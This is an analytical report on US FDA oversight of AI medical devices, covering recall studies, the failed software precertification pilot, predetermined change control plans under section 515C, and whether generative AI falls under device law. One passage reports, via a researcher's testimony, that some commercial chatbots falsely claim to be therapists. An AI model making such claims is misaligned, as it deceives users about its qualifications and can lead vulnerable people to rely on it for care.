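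Many reports contained too little information to be useful. None gave the location of the event, and 73% did not indicate whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports for devices in general. Only two reports recorded a death, and neither death was related to the device. In another case, a heart analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment, and the company traced the mistake to a human analyst.

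Three studies have counted recalls. They differ in their samples and cut-off dates, which may explain part of the spread.

| Study | Devices | Recalled | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (2025) | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 recall events, 43% of them within a year of clearance |
| Lin and colleagues (2025) | 691 | 40 (5.8%) | 113 recalls, 75% of them for software problems |
| Ren and colleagues (2026) | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | Median of 458 days from authorization to recall |

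Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) report in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* that the share of recalls in the first year was about double for AI-enabled devices compared with the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. They suspect that the 510(k) process overlooks early failures. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall, after adjustment for company type, year and medical specialty.

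*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. In the raw figures, makers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The link was weaker in the full statistical model, where the range of plausible values for devices with missing study information included no effect.

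Early recalls look more like the result of faults present at clearance than of later changes. Recalls could undercount drift, though, because somebody has to notice a problem first. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls, so their count would not include a faulty model that its maker quietly retrained.

The recall figures are also weaker evidence about AI than they seem. Ren and colleagues found that makers had recalled 12.1% of products combining software with hardware but only 2.1% of standalone software. Some of the recalls listed in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) were for short battery life or a faulty locking mechanism. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) points out that event counts lack reliable figures for how often people use the devices,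 and that the AI's contribution often can't be isolated from them.

Another result bears more directly on the FDA's powers, because researchers in two studies could find no warning in the public reporting systems for more than half of the recalled devices. In the study by Lin and colleagues, 26 of the 40 recalled devices had no adverse event on record. Ren and colleagues searched both the FDA's database and safety notices from 18 European countries, and 22 of their 43 recalled devices appeared in neither.

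### Asking how to measure performance

In its September 2025 call for evidence, *Request For Public Comment*, the FDA acknowledged that makers test many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, and that such tests are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The agency asked what measures of safety and reliability people use in practice, where the data come from, how they define a decline in performance, and what should trigger a closer look. Newberger (2025), in *Request for Comments*, interprets the FDA's main concern as whether devices stay safe and effective throughout their life cycle.

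The FDA's questions were about method, and it stated that it was not proposing any policy. Congress raised the question of legal authority when it ordered the agency to assess its authority over devices in use and report back within 90 days of the passage of its 2026 funding.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every quarter if they have significantly updated the training data or if the conditions of use have changed substantially. The FDA could probably impose this duty under its existing power to require reports, provided it wrote a regulation and kept the burden reasonable. The reports would give the FDA more information about retraining and new settings. They would help less with drift because, as Babic and colleagues accept, the patients a device is used on can change without the manufacturer knowing.

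## Why did the FDA conclude it could not certify developers instead of products?

The rules on changed devices determine whether a particular change to a product needs review. In July 2017 the FDA began testing whether it could assess developers instead, through the Software Precertification Pilot Program, or Pre-Cert. It would examine how a developer builds, tests and monitors software, and if the developer did this well, its products and updates would get a lighter review or none. Nine companies took part, and the trade publication MedTech Dive named Apple, Fitbit and Johnson & Johnson among them.

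The FDA's precertification pilot is the clearest recorded attempt to fit the 1976 device law to fast-changing software. It ended in September 2022 with a report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*, in which the agency called its plan "not practical to implement under our current statutory and regulatory authorities".

### How precertification would have worked

The FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019) gives the fullest account of the plan. It consists of three documents: a working model of the eventual programme, a regulatory framework explaining how the pilot would fit existing law, and a test plan. The case for the programme rested on how quickly developers can change software. According to the working model, software developers modify their products every few weeks to months, while hardware makers do so every few months to years. Developers can also repair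 faults quickly if they don't have to wait for a review.

A company would begin with an *excellence appraisal*, a visit of two to five days by the FDA or, eventually, an accredited outside assessor. The appraisers would look for product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a "proactive culture". They would talk to the engineers and clinicians doing the work, and study the indicators the company used to manage itself, which it could largely choose. The FDA's examples included the ratio of positive to negative user sentiment after a new feature and the number of bugs that came back after an update. A company with a limited track record could earn Level 1 certification, and one with a proven record could earn Level 2.

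The next step was *review determination*. The company would place its product in one of four risk types from an international scheme, and the FDA would confirm the choice. If the product needed review, the FDA would conduct a *streamlined review* of product-specific matters such as clinical performance, cybersecurity and labelling. The company would omit most documents about its development process, because the appraisal had already covered it. After launch, the company would collect data on the product's *real-world performance* and share results with the FDA periodically, perhaps every quarter. Recurring safety problems or a merger could trigger a new appraisal.

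The working model proposed these levels of review:

| Risk type | What the software does | First version | Major change | Minor change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IV | Diagnoses or treats a critical condition | Streamlined | Streamlined | None |
| III | Guides care in a critical condition; diagnoses or treats a serious one | Streamlined | Level 1: streamlined. Level 2: none | None |
| II | Informs care in a critical condition; guides care in a serious one; diagnoses or treats a non-serious one | Level 1: streamlined. Level 2: none | None | None |
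| I | Lower-risk functions | None | None | None |

This went much further than the rules in force, which require a new 510(k) for a major change to a cleared device. A Level 2 company could have made a major change to Type III software without any review.

The lung-nodule program marks possible nodules for a radiologist, which could plausibly be described as either detecting a life-threatening disease (Type IV) or identifying early signs of one (Type III). If it were classed as Type IV, each significant retraining would still have gone to the FDA. If it were classed as Type III, a Level 2 maker could have retrained it as often as it liked.

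### Early objections

Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who represented a coalition of software developers, admired the idea of precertification but thought it unlawful. In a July 2018 letter, excerpted in Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in "Industry Lawyer"*, he argued that the plan exceeded the FDA's powers over classification, 510(k) notices, surveillance after sale and enforcement. The FDA could argue that precertification was a new form of 510(k) or that it could make the 510(k) process optional, but Thompson thought neither argument had legal merit. He wanted the agency to ask Congress for the power and then write regulations to use it.

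Thompson's most concrete objection concerned inspections. Section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the FDA inspect facilities to check that they comply with the statute. In his reading, it doesn't let inspectors go through a company's financial, personnel or research data, or most of its sales data. An appraisal of company culture would need some of this, since the FDA planned to look at leadership, staffing and business objectives. Willing companies would hand it over, but Thompson, who wrote that statutes exist "for when things go sideways", was thinking about later disputes.

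In October 2018, three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith, wrote to the FDA asking for information about the pilot. The agency replied in detail in June 2019. By then it had published its plan for working within existing law.

### The De Novo plan

The FDA had no express power to certify companies, so its regulatory framework relied on the De Novo route. When the agency places a new type of device in Class II, it sets "special controls", which all devices of that type must meet. The FDA reasoned that it could include parts of the appraisal in these controls, along with duties to collect data after sale. If the controls adequately addressed the risks of a later modification, and the intended use stayed the same, the company could make that modification without a new 510(k). The appraisal records and a shortened application would together contain everything the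 statute requires for a De Novo request.

Commissioner Scott Gottlieb argued in a statement that testing the programme within current authorities was the most efficient approach (quoted in MobiHealthNews, *FDA looks to De Novo pathway model as it unveils updates*). McCarty described the plan as a response to critics who had called the original proposal extralegal (*FDA falls back to de novo path for software pre-cert*, 2019).

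In the working model, the FDA warned that it might need more statutory authority for the finished programme. It gave the same warning about its authority in its 2019 paper on AI software. In the test plan, it assumed that Congress would have to legislate before precertified companies could take lower-risk products straight to market. The pilot could not offer this direct route, which was the main attraction of the idea.

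The pilot could only simulate reviews based on appraisals, and no product reached the market on the basis of one. Each company in the prospective tests would file a full traditional application, which the FDA would use to make its official decision. A separate team of reviewers would receive a mock package, with appraisal results in place of some of the usual documents, and try to judge from it whether the product was safe and effective. If they found gaps, they could request specific items from the full application.

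### Reactions in 2019

Several experts thought the FDA had kept the first stage of precertification within the law by narrowing it, according to Medtech Insight's *Pre-Cert Program Will Start Off Slow With De Novo Framing*. Mulero (2019) reports in *Experts Discuss CDRH Proposals That May Require New Authorities* that Aaron Josephson, a former official in the FDA's device centre, thought the agency needed no new authority to explore precertification but might need it to certify anyone. He doubted that De Novo was the ideal basis and would have preferred a specific power.

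Yarmela Pavlovic, a partner at Hogan Lovells, was more open to relying on existing law. She noted that the FDA had already done something similar for certain diagnostic tests by creating a new kind of exemption from 510(k) review. The agency has to issue a regulation for each such exemption and might regard that as sufficient authority. To her knowledge, nobody had challenged the practice, but as with other lenient readings, the lack of a challenge is only weak support.

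Enforcement was harder to fit into the old law. Ben Zegarelli, a lawyer at Mintz Levin, told MedTech Dive that the FDA's recalls and warning letters depend on a product's clearance, not the company's process. He somewhat overstated this, since makers must also follow the FDA's quality rules. But a company could fall short of "excellence" without breaking any of those rules, and it isn't clear what the agency could then have done about products already on sale.

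The three senators were not satisfied either. On October 30, 2019, they published the FDA's June reply with a second letter. According to *Senators Warren, Murray, and Smith Raise Further Questions About the FDA's Oversight* (2019), from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, they still doubted whether the proposed system could adequately protect the public and whether the FDA had authority to conduct even the pilot. They asked about the agency's progress in developing the pilot and testing whether it worked, with answers due by November 20.

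The legal objection to the pilot seems weaker than the safety objection. The FDA based its official decisions on full applications, reviewed under the ordinary standards, and companies had volunteered for the rest. The legal objection was much stronger against the eventual programme, in which some products and major changes would have skipped review.

### Why the test was so small

The FDA limited the pilot to nine participants because of the Paperwork Reduction Act, a general law on how federal agencies collect information. Under that law, an agency that wants identical information from ten or more persons must first get approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The limit did not come from the device statute, and the FDA could in principle have removed it by obtaining approval. Mulero reported that the agency opened the pilot to more volunteers in May 2019, but the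 FDA still cited the limit of nine in its closing report as a reason for the shortage of devices.

The De Novo route caused a more serious problem, because special controls apply to a type of device, not to a company. Suppose a pilot participant had won authorization for a new sleep-apnoea app, on condition that its maker followed certain appraised practices and reported its defect rates. A rival outside the pilot later wanting to sell an equivalent app would have had to meet the same condition. In 2019 the FDA had written of including appraisal elements "for organizations who opt to pursue certification". By 2022 it had concluded that it could not limit the controls to those organizations.

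This looks like a gap in the statute. Special controls apply equally to every maker of a device type, so the FDA could not use them to treat a trusted maker differently from its competitors, as precertification requires. The FDA could have left the appraisal out of the controls, but the appraisal would then have had no legal force.

The FDA also could not make participants supply information beyond what the statute already required. Participants volunteered a lot, but the agency found it hard to harmonize information from different companies and turn it into a repeatable method. The statute may have been less of a barrier here than the report suggests, because the FDA's power to require reports by regulation might have covered performance data on devices already in use. That power would be a much less natural basis for demanding records of a company's staffing or management.

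With nine participants and a focus on De Novo, the pilot had few devices to study. FDA Law Blog's *Updates to FDA's Software Pre-Certification Program* (2019) had warned of this at the start, raising the kind of questions the FDA asks device makers about their trials. The test plan gave no sample size. It would treat the model as confirmed once the framework "remains static over multiple premarket submissions", but it gave no number of submissions and no reason why this would confirm the model.

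Relying on De Novo also meant that the tests centred on products seeking their first authorization. They could therefore provide little evidence on whether a well-run company can safely update its software without review, although the pace of updates was a major reason for the pilot.

### What the appraisals could not establish

The FDA compiled 250 performance indicators and metrics from site visits, appraisals, a public workshop, written comments and the literature. They fall into nine categories: complaints, data quality, defects, device activations and user adherence, regression testing, releases, rollbacks, services, and security. Some of these directly concern changes to a product. Regression testing checks that an update has not broken something that used to work, and a rollback restores an earlier version.

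Listing indicators doesn't show that they predict safe products. The pilot's test plan had proposed to find out whether excellence in an organization is "highly correlated" with excellence in its individual products, but the closing report gives no such correlation. Instead, the "fundamental premises" it lists for the appraisals include the plausible assumption that rigorous processes result in safe and effective software.

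The FDA caused some of the difficulty itself. To avoid constraining the design too early, it ran the first appraisals without fixed criteria, and the results were not specific enough to support regulatory decisions. When reviewers tried using appraisal summaries in place of the usual software documents, the summaries often raised more questions than they answered. The FDA found that reviewers needed either a short statement that the company had passed, which they would simply accept, or a detailed report they could study. Lenz (2022), in *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, points out that writing the detailed report might be as much work as writing the documents it was meant to replace.

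Industry groups also disagreed about which companies deserved trust. In comments reported by MedTech Dive, the Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance wanted to reserve Level 2 certification for companies that had released medical devices. The Consumer Technology Association, whose members included Sony and IBM, preferred the FDA's looser standard of a track record with products in general, but asked which kinds would count. The imaging group also wanted a procedure for withdrawing certification from companies that turned out to be "not as excellent as previously thought".

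Most importantly, the FDA concluded that appraisals "would not be sufficient to take the place of" product-by-product reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity "for all moderate-risk devices". This could mean either that some of these devices might not need such reviews or that all of them do. Lenz reads it as apparently confirming that Class II devices need premarket review. The FDA also wanted further work before identifying any low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough.

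An appraisal of the nodule program's maker might establish that the company tests every release, fixes bugs quickly and can restore the previous version within an hour, but it can't show that this year's retrained model still finds small nodules on images from a new scanner. To know that, someone has to look at the model's results, before release or soon afterwards. Josephson raised this problem in 2019, when he asked how anyone could call a product safe and effective "without actually looking at the product".

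The finding also weakens the case that precertification would save time. The FDA suggested that future reviews of appraised companies could focus mainly on clinical performance and cybersecurity. But FDA Law Blog wrote in 2019 that the process documents a company could leave out are a small part of an application and rarely delay it, and that performance data and the FDA's questions about it are more likely to cause delay. If so, precertification would have left the slowest part of the review in place.

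### What a new statute would have changed

If Congress had given the FDA authority in 2018 to certify developers, the agency could have set conditions for certified companies alone, required data in a standard form, withdrawn certificates and stopped relying on the De Novo pathway. It would still have lacked evidence that a good appraisal of a developer predicts safe updates, but with more devices and comparable data, it would have had a much better chance of finding out.

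In autumn 2019 Marisa Cruz, a senior adviser on digital health at the FDA, said the agency wanted a clear outcome from its test plan before going to Congress, according to MedTech Dive. Her colleague Bakul Patel thought the agency needed to get the legislation right the first time, because changes are so hard to pass. This was prudent, but the existing statute restricted the test that was supposed to show what a new statute should contain. Three years later the FDA concluded that it needed legislation but still did not specify the powers it wanted.

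The closing report is also a more limited legal admission than it may appear. *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* (Al-Faruque, 2022) says the FDA conceded that it lacked the legal authority to create the programme as first envisioned. But the agency's own phrase was "not practical", which is weaker than "unlawful". No court ever ruled on the question, though a later challenger could still quote the report.

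Thompson felt vindicated, and told Al-Faruque that the FDA had wasted years on a programme it should have known was not feasible under its existing powers. He also blamed the device industry for encouraging the agency. But he thought the agency could use much of its 2019 proposal on planned changes to AI software under existing law, without waiting for Congress. He said it had already authorized several products on that basis.

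## What did Congress change by allowing updates to be approved in advance?

The FDA began authorizing devices with predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in 2020, while the precertification pilot was still running. Congress first provided for such plans in December 2022. They were already in use by then, so it isn't obvious how much the new law added.

### Plans before the statute

Hogan Lovells' *Five highlights from FDA's new AI device regulation action plan* describes the two parts of a plan for changes in the FDA's 2019 discussion paper on AI software. The "pre-specifications" listed the types of change a maker expected, and the "algorithm change protocol" set out how the maker would carry them out while managing the risks to patients.

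Caption Health used a plan of this kind for Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. It assesses the image as the user moves the probe, suggests adjustments, and records a clip once the quality is good enough. The FDA authorized the software through the De Novo route in February 2020. The agency noted the company's use of a change control plan when it published an action plan for AI software in January 2021, MedTech Dive reported.

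The agency's special controls for this type of device also require makers to plan for changes. One control, in text published by the consultancy Innolitics, requires a "detailed protocol" that specifies how large a future change must be before it "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". Those words match the regulation on changes to cleared devices. The protocol must also include the metrics, acceptance criteria and methods for testing changes within its scope. In effect, the maker and the FDA agree in advance where the regulation's threshold lies for this product.

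Special controls apply to every manufacturer of a device type, which made them a poor basis for precertification. They are better suited to requiring manufacturers to write a change protocol, because the agency can reasonably ask that of all of them.

In July 2020 Caption Health filed a 510(k) to modify its plan for updating its software, though it had not changed the software itself. The FDA cleared the submission two months later. Under the modified plan, the company would train, tune and lock every new algorithm before release. The plan did not cover algorithms that keep learning in the field.

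In its 2021 action plan, the FDA promised draft guidance on these plans within the year, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Publishes Action Plan for Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The agency published the draft in April 2023, about three months after Congress acted.

### Section 515C clause by clause

Section 515C, *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, became law on December 29, 2022, as part of a large spending bill. It isn't limited to AI, and in August 2024 the FDA published separate draft guidance for devices without AI, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*.

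The holder of a device's premarket approval (PMA) need not file a supplement for a change consistent with an approved plan. The section expressly overrides the part of the statute that otherwise requires one. The plan must describe planned changes that would normally need a supplement, and the FDA may approve it "if the device remains safe and effective without any change".

Read literally, this condition applies to the device as it stands on the day of approval, so a maker can't win approval for a weak product by promising to repair it later. But the clause doesn't require the *changed* device to be safe. The Congressional Research Service's summary omits the clause's last three words, which makes the condition seem to apply to the updated version.

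The FDA reaches much the same result in its guidance, which tells makers that reviewers must find reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, or substantial equivalence, for the device "including each modification specified in the PCCP". This policy is sensible, and the agency has discretion to adopt it because the statute says only that it "may" approve a plan. But the requirement comes more from that discretion and the FDA's general review standards than from the clause itself.

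The rule for devices cleared through the 510(k) process has the same condition about the unchanged device and adds a second, that the device "would remain substantially equivalent to the predicate", meaning the device already on sale with which the maker compared its own. This second condition applies to the changed version. It also limits the changes a plan can include, because substantial equivalence requires the same intended use.

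The statute contains no matching limit for approved devices. But in its guidance, the FDA requires every plan to keep a device within its intended use, and it cites section 515C for both approved and cleared devices. A PMA holder could argue that the agency has added a limit that the statute does not contain.

For both kinds of device, the FDA may require a plan to include labelling that users need as the device changes, notification if the device doesn't function as intended under the plan, and performance requirements for the changes.

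**Comparison devices.** A rival seeking 510(k) clearance may use as its comparison device, or predicate, only the version that the FDA cleared or approved, before any changes made under the plan. If the maker of the lung-nodule program retrained it three times under a plan, a competitor could not use any of the retrained versions as its predicate. Without this clause, other companies could win clearance by comparing their products with a version that the FDA had never examined. If the maker later obtains a new clearance for a device that includes the changes, the FDA accepts that version as a predicate.

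### The missing De Novo route

Section 515C covers devices "approved" through a PMA and devices "cleared" through a 510(k). It does not mention De Novo requests, the route Caption Guidance had used. The omission is hard to dismiss as shorthand, because the preceding section of the Code, which Congress passed in 2016, lists all three kinds of application in one sentence.

The FDA covers De Novo requests in its guidance anyway, but under a different legal basis, the De Novo provision itself (section 513(f)(2)). The agency explains in a footnote that the De Novo route lets it develop special controls that provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, and that those controls may include requirements for a plan.

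| Route | Legal basis for a plan | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| PMA | Section 515C(a) | The device is safe and effective without the changes |
| 510(k) | Section 515C(b) | The same, and the device would remain substantially equivalent to its predicate |
| De Novo | Section 513(f)(2) | General and special controls give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |

Another Caption Health product estimates the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart pumps out with each beat. The FDA received the De Novo request for it three months before section 515C became law and granted the request in February 2023, two months after enactment. In June 2026 the agency added the new device type to its regulations in the Federal Register's *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026), under a name that ends "with predetermined change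 control plan". The special controls require the maker to document the planned modifications and how it will develop and test them, assess their risks, and give users a version history.

The special controls don't expressly exempt later updates from a new 510(k), and the order states that the device type remains subject to 510(k) notification. The FDA's argument is presumably similar to the one it made for precertification in 2019, that a change needs no new submission if the controls already address its risks. That is a plausible reading of the older law, but Congress did not write it into section 515C. A challenger would say that Congress exempted planned changes on two routes and left out the third, De Novo. The FDA could answer that it had authorized De Novo devices with plans since 2020 and that Congress did nothing to stop it.

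A lawsuit seems unlikely, because makers benefit from the lenient reading. A cautious maker could also remove the doubt by filing a 510(k) for its own device that includes the plan, much as Caption Health did in 2020. Once the FDA cleared that submission, section 515C(b) would apply directly.

### The three parts of a plan

The FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and a new version on August 18, 2025. Both versions divide a plan into three parts, which the December 2024 text explains in detail.

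The *description of modifications* lists each change the maker plans and the reason for it. The FDA recommended including a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting images from another scanner, and tuning the device for a subgroup of the patients it already covers. The agency thought it usually could not judge in advance whether a change to the device's approved uses would be safe, but it left room for small ones, such as naming an additional compatible device.

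The *modification protocol* explains how the maker will carry out each change. It has four components:

- data management, including how the maker will keep test data away from the people and processes that train the model;
- retraining, including what will trigger it, such as a certain amount of new data or a detected drift;
- performance evaluation, with the study design, statistical tests and acceptance criteria fixed beforehand;
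- update procedures, including how the maker will inform users, revise the labelling and monitor the device afterwards.

The maker must link every listed change to a test in the protocol. If a version fails its test and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker records the result and doesn't release that version.

The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks. It compares the device after each individual change with the original, explains how one change affects another, and describes the cumulative effect of all the changes.

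None of this guidance binds a maker, but an authorized plan does. The FDA says that a departure from the plan will likely need a new submission, and that a device changed in breach of its plan would generally be "adulterated and misbranded". Selling such a device is illegal, and the agency can ask a court to seize it or to stop the sales. Changing the plan itself will also generally need FDA review.

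A maker's record also matters, though far less than it would have under precertification. The FDA must refuse a plan in a PMA application if the maker's manufacturing methods or controls violate the agency's quality rules. For a 510(k), it can withhold clearance over such a violation only if the violation is substantially likely to create a serious risk to health.

### Automatic and site-specific updates

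In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA accepted that a plan could cover changes that software makes by itself ("continuous learning") and changes that differ between hospitals. The maker has to state which changes are automatic, how often they will happen, and what local conditions justify a local version. The agency suggested that makers set "boundaries or guardrails" for automatic updates and encouraged them to consult it before applying.

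Companies no longer have a blanket legal reason to switch off a device's learning before sale. Section 515C refers to "planned changes that may be made to the device" and doesn't require a person to make them. A company could argue that a change is planned if the plan fixes its limits and the test it must pass, even if nobody knows the exact new settings in advance. However, the word "planned" fits this reading awkwardly, and the FDA promised only to consider such plans case by case. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that an authorized plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of a model.

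Makers still mostly lock their products after authorization, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on governing adaptive medical AI. The difficulty of testing is probably one reason. If the nodule program adapted itself separately at 200 hospitals, the maker would need to show that each version still met the acceptance criteria, and a small clinic might see too few confirmed nodules in a year for a useful test.

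### Three updates to the nodule program

So far the invented lung-nodule program has had a simple rule in its plan, under which a retrained version must miss no more nodules than the previous one. Suppose the plan instead sets a numerical floor for sensitivity, the share of real nodules that the program finds. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval must be at least 87%. A common approximation for the lower end is

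*p* − 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the share found in the test and *n* is the number of nodules tested.

In the first year, the retrained program finds 455 of 500 nodules, or 91%. The lower bound is about 88.5%, so the maker can release the update without asking the FDA.

A year later the maker has only 100 new test nodules, and the program finds 91 of them. The sensitivity is again 91%, but the lower bound falls to about 85.4% and the update fails. The new version may be just as good as the old one, but the test was too small to show it. At an observed sensitivity of 91%, the maker would have needed about 200 nodules to pass. (The formula also treats every nodule as independent. Several nodules often come from one patient, so a real test would need to be somewhat larger.)

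The third update finds nodules as well as before but also marks emphysema, a form of lung damage. It is outside the plan regardless of its score, because the plan doesn't list the change and the program would now look for a second disease. The maker has to assess the update under the ordinary rules and would almost certainly need a new submission.

A maker might be tempted to repeat a failed test. A program whose true sensitivity is only 87% has roughly a one-in-thirty chance of passing the 500-nodule test by luck. If the maker tried ten times with fresh nodules, the chance of at least one pass would be nearly 30%. The FDA's guidance allows a repeat if the maker finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, so the strictness of the test depends partly on how honestly the maker investigates.

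The figures also depend on who decides what counts as a nodule. The guidance recommends a justified reference standard, which for scans is usually the judgment of expert readers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA has set no validation thresholds for language models used as judges. The paper proposes that if such a model selects an update under an authorized plan, the maker should document an independent clinical evaluation of the change.

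### How small losses add up

A plan can also fail gradually. Suppose the nodule program starts at 91% sensitivity, and its plan allows each new version to be up to one percentage point worse than the one before, perhaps because the update reduces false alarms. After five annual updates, sensitivity could fall to 86%. Every update would have met the plan's limit, but the program would now miss 140 of every 1,000 nodules instead of 90.

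The December 2024 guidance addressed this by recommending that the maker compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. The second update, at 89%, would fail if the same one-point allowance were measured against the original. It would also fail the 87% floor, which requires a version to find at least 449 of 500 nodules (89.8%).

An update to Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, followed a similar pattern. The FDA authorized the程序 through De Novo with a plan, and *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how its maker later retrained it. The new version had to meet the original device's targets for overall sensitivity and specificity. In subgroups of patients, it could perform worse than the previous version only within an accepted margin. The fixed targets guard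 against gradual decline across all patients. The subgroup comparison described was only with the previous version, which would offer less protection over a long series of updates.

Comparing an update with the original device also has a weakness if the conditions of use change. The original nodule program may find 91% of nodules on old scanners but only 84% on new ones. A retrained version that finds 86% on the new scanners beats the original, but it misses 14% of nodules, compared with the 9% expected when the FDA cleared the product. A fixed minimum detection rate, tested on recent patients, would prevent this.

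### Few makers have used plans

The best count comes from *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026), which identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had an authorized plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

The researchers also searched public documents for details of those plans and found a list of modifications for 90% of them, a modification protocol for 83%, a plan for notifying users for 74%, and an impact assessment for 72%. All four were present for 72%. The FDA may have seen more in the confidential files. Among the devices with a notification plan, 30% included direct correspondence with users, while 70% relied on changes to labelling or instructions, which users could easily overlook.

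The count probably misses some plans. The researchers dated the first plan to the third quarter of 2023, but Caption Health's ejection-fraction software, authorized that February, includes one, according to an FDA summary. The FDA's database lists Cardiac Guidance, a Caption Health product cleared in January 2025, as having no authorized plan. Yet it has the same product code as Caption Guidance, whose device type must have a protocol for future changes. The company may have dropped its formal plan, or the database may not count that kind of protocol. Even if the true number of plans were double the reported number, about nine in ten devices would have none.

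Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible "missed opportunity" and say the barriers remain unidentified. They found that makers with different levels of experience could generally obtain authorization. One likely reason for the low use is that a plan saves less work than it seems to. The FDA expects the maker to generate the same evidence for each change that it would otherwise have submitted, so a plan mainly spares the maker the wait for a review. In return, the maker has to predict its updates before the product is on sale and defend them to reviewers who might otherwise have cleared the device sooner. If the FDA and the maker can't agree on the plan, the FDA may authorize the device once the maker withdraws the plan. Other makers may not intend to retrain.

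### What the statute added

Section 515C clearly changed the law for high-risk devices, because only Congress could create an exception to the statutory duty to file supplements. However, relatively few AI devices are high-risk. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* describes a comparable exception in European law.

For cleared devices, the law mainly made an existing practice more legally secure. The FDA had cleared Caption Health's modified plan two years earlier, relying on special controls and its own regulation. Even Thompson, the critic of precertification, accepted that existing law allowed much of this, but no court had ruled on the question. After *Loper Bright*, the agency would have had to persuade a judge that a significant change needed no 510(k). Now it can cite an express exemption, and in one clearance letter it told the maker that section 515C(b)(1) applies to its plan.

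The section also allowed the FDA to attach conditions to one company's plan. The agency can set performance requirements for the nodule program's retrainings without imposing them on every similar product. This provides a small part of the authority that precertification lacked, but it applies to a specific product's updates and does not let the FDA certify the company.

The law does little for the other kinds of change. An unplanned update still needs the ordinary assessment. A plan could cover a switch to a supplier's new model if the maker controlled the timing and tested the new version first, but not if the supplier switched without notice. A plan helps with drift only if the maker detects the decline and has already listed retraining as a response.

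Congress also left out the periodic reports that the FDA had proposed in 2019 in return for advance permission. Section 515C expressly mentions notification only where a device fails to function as intended under its plan. In its guidance, the FDA anticipates that makers will monitor performance, but it does not ask makers of cleared devices for regular reports on updates that go well. Such a maker should summarize its changes in its next submission, but the FDA doesn't intend to review their adequacy again. If the maker of the nodule program never needs another clearance, the FDA may never see the program's annual test results unless an inspector asks for them.

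## Does medical device law cover generative AI?

The FDA's authority over software and its updates, including 510(k) notices and recall orders, covers only products that count as "devices". The lung-nodule program is clearly a device. Generative AI, which produces new text or images in response to open-ended requests, is harder to classify, and an update can change whether a product counts as a device.

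### What makes software a device

The statute covers an instrument, machine or similar article, including any component, that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the body. The same test applies to AI, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), which adds that the FDA doesn't typically regulate AI for tasks such as scheduling or billing. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices".

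Whether a product is a device depends largely on the company's intent. A strip of elastic is a device if a company sells it to support a sprained knee, but not if the company sells it to tie up tomato plants. The FDA looks for intent in the company's claims and advertising, the product's design, and how the company sells it.

Intended use is hard to establish for a general-purpose model. The company sells one product for writing, programming and many other tasks, and the user chooses to use it for a medical purpose. The model can also make claims that the company didn't write. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told FDA advisers that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, MedTech Dive reported. That claim would be strong evidence of intended use if a manufacturer printed it on a box, but it is weaker evidence when a model produces it in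 one conversation and the company's terms forbid medical use. The FDA could still point to how the company designed the product.

Commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's oversight, even though nearly a quarter of language-model users in one study said they had used a model for mental health. Widespread medical use doesn't by itself show that the company intended its chatbot to be used that way.

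Officials and outsiders disagree about whether the FDA has authorized a generative AI device. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that it had not. But Innolitics treats UpDoc's software, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a device with a language-model function. It says the product holds a conversation but follows a fixed protocol internally. Perhaps the FDA regards the protocol as the device and the conversation as its interface, which would reconcile the two accounts.

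### The software Congress excluded

In 2016 Congress added section 520(o) to the statute, which removes several kinds of software from the device definition. The Congressional Research Service lists administrative support, encouragement of a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease, electronic patient records, and the storage, transfer or display of certain data. The last exclusion covers clinical decision support, meaning software that helps a professional decide about a patient. It applies only if the software meets four conditions:

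1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern from a signal-acquisition system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that the professional need not rely primarily on them.

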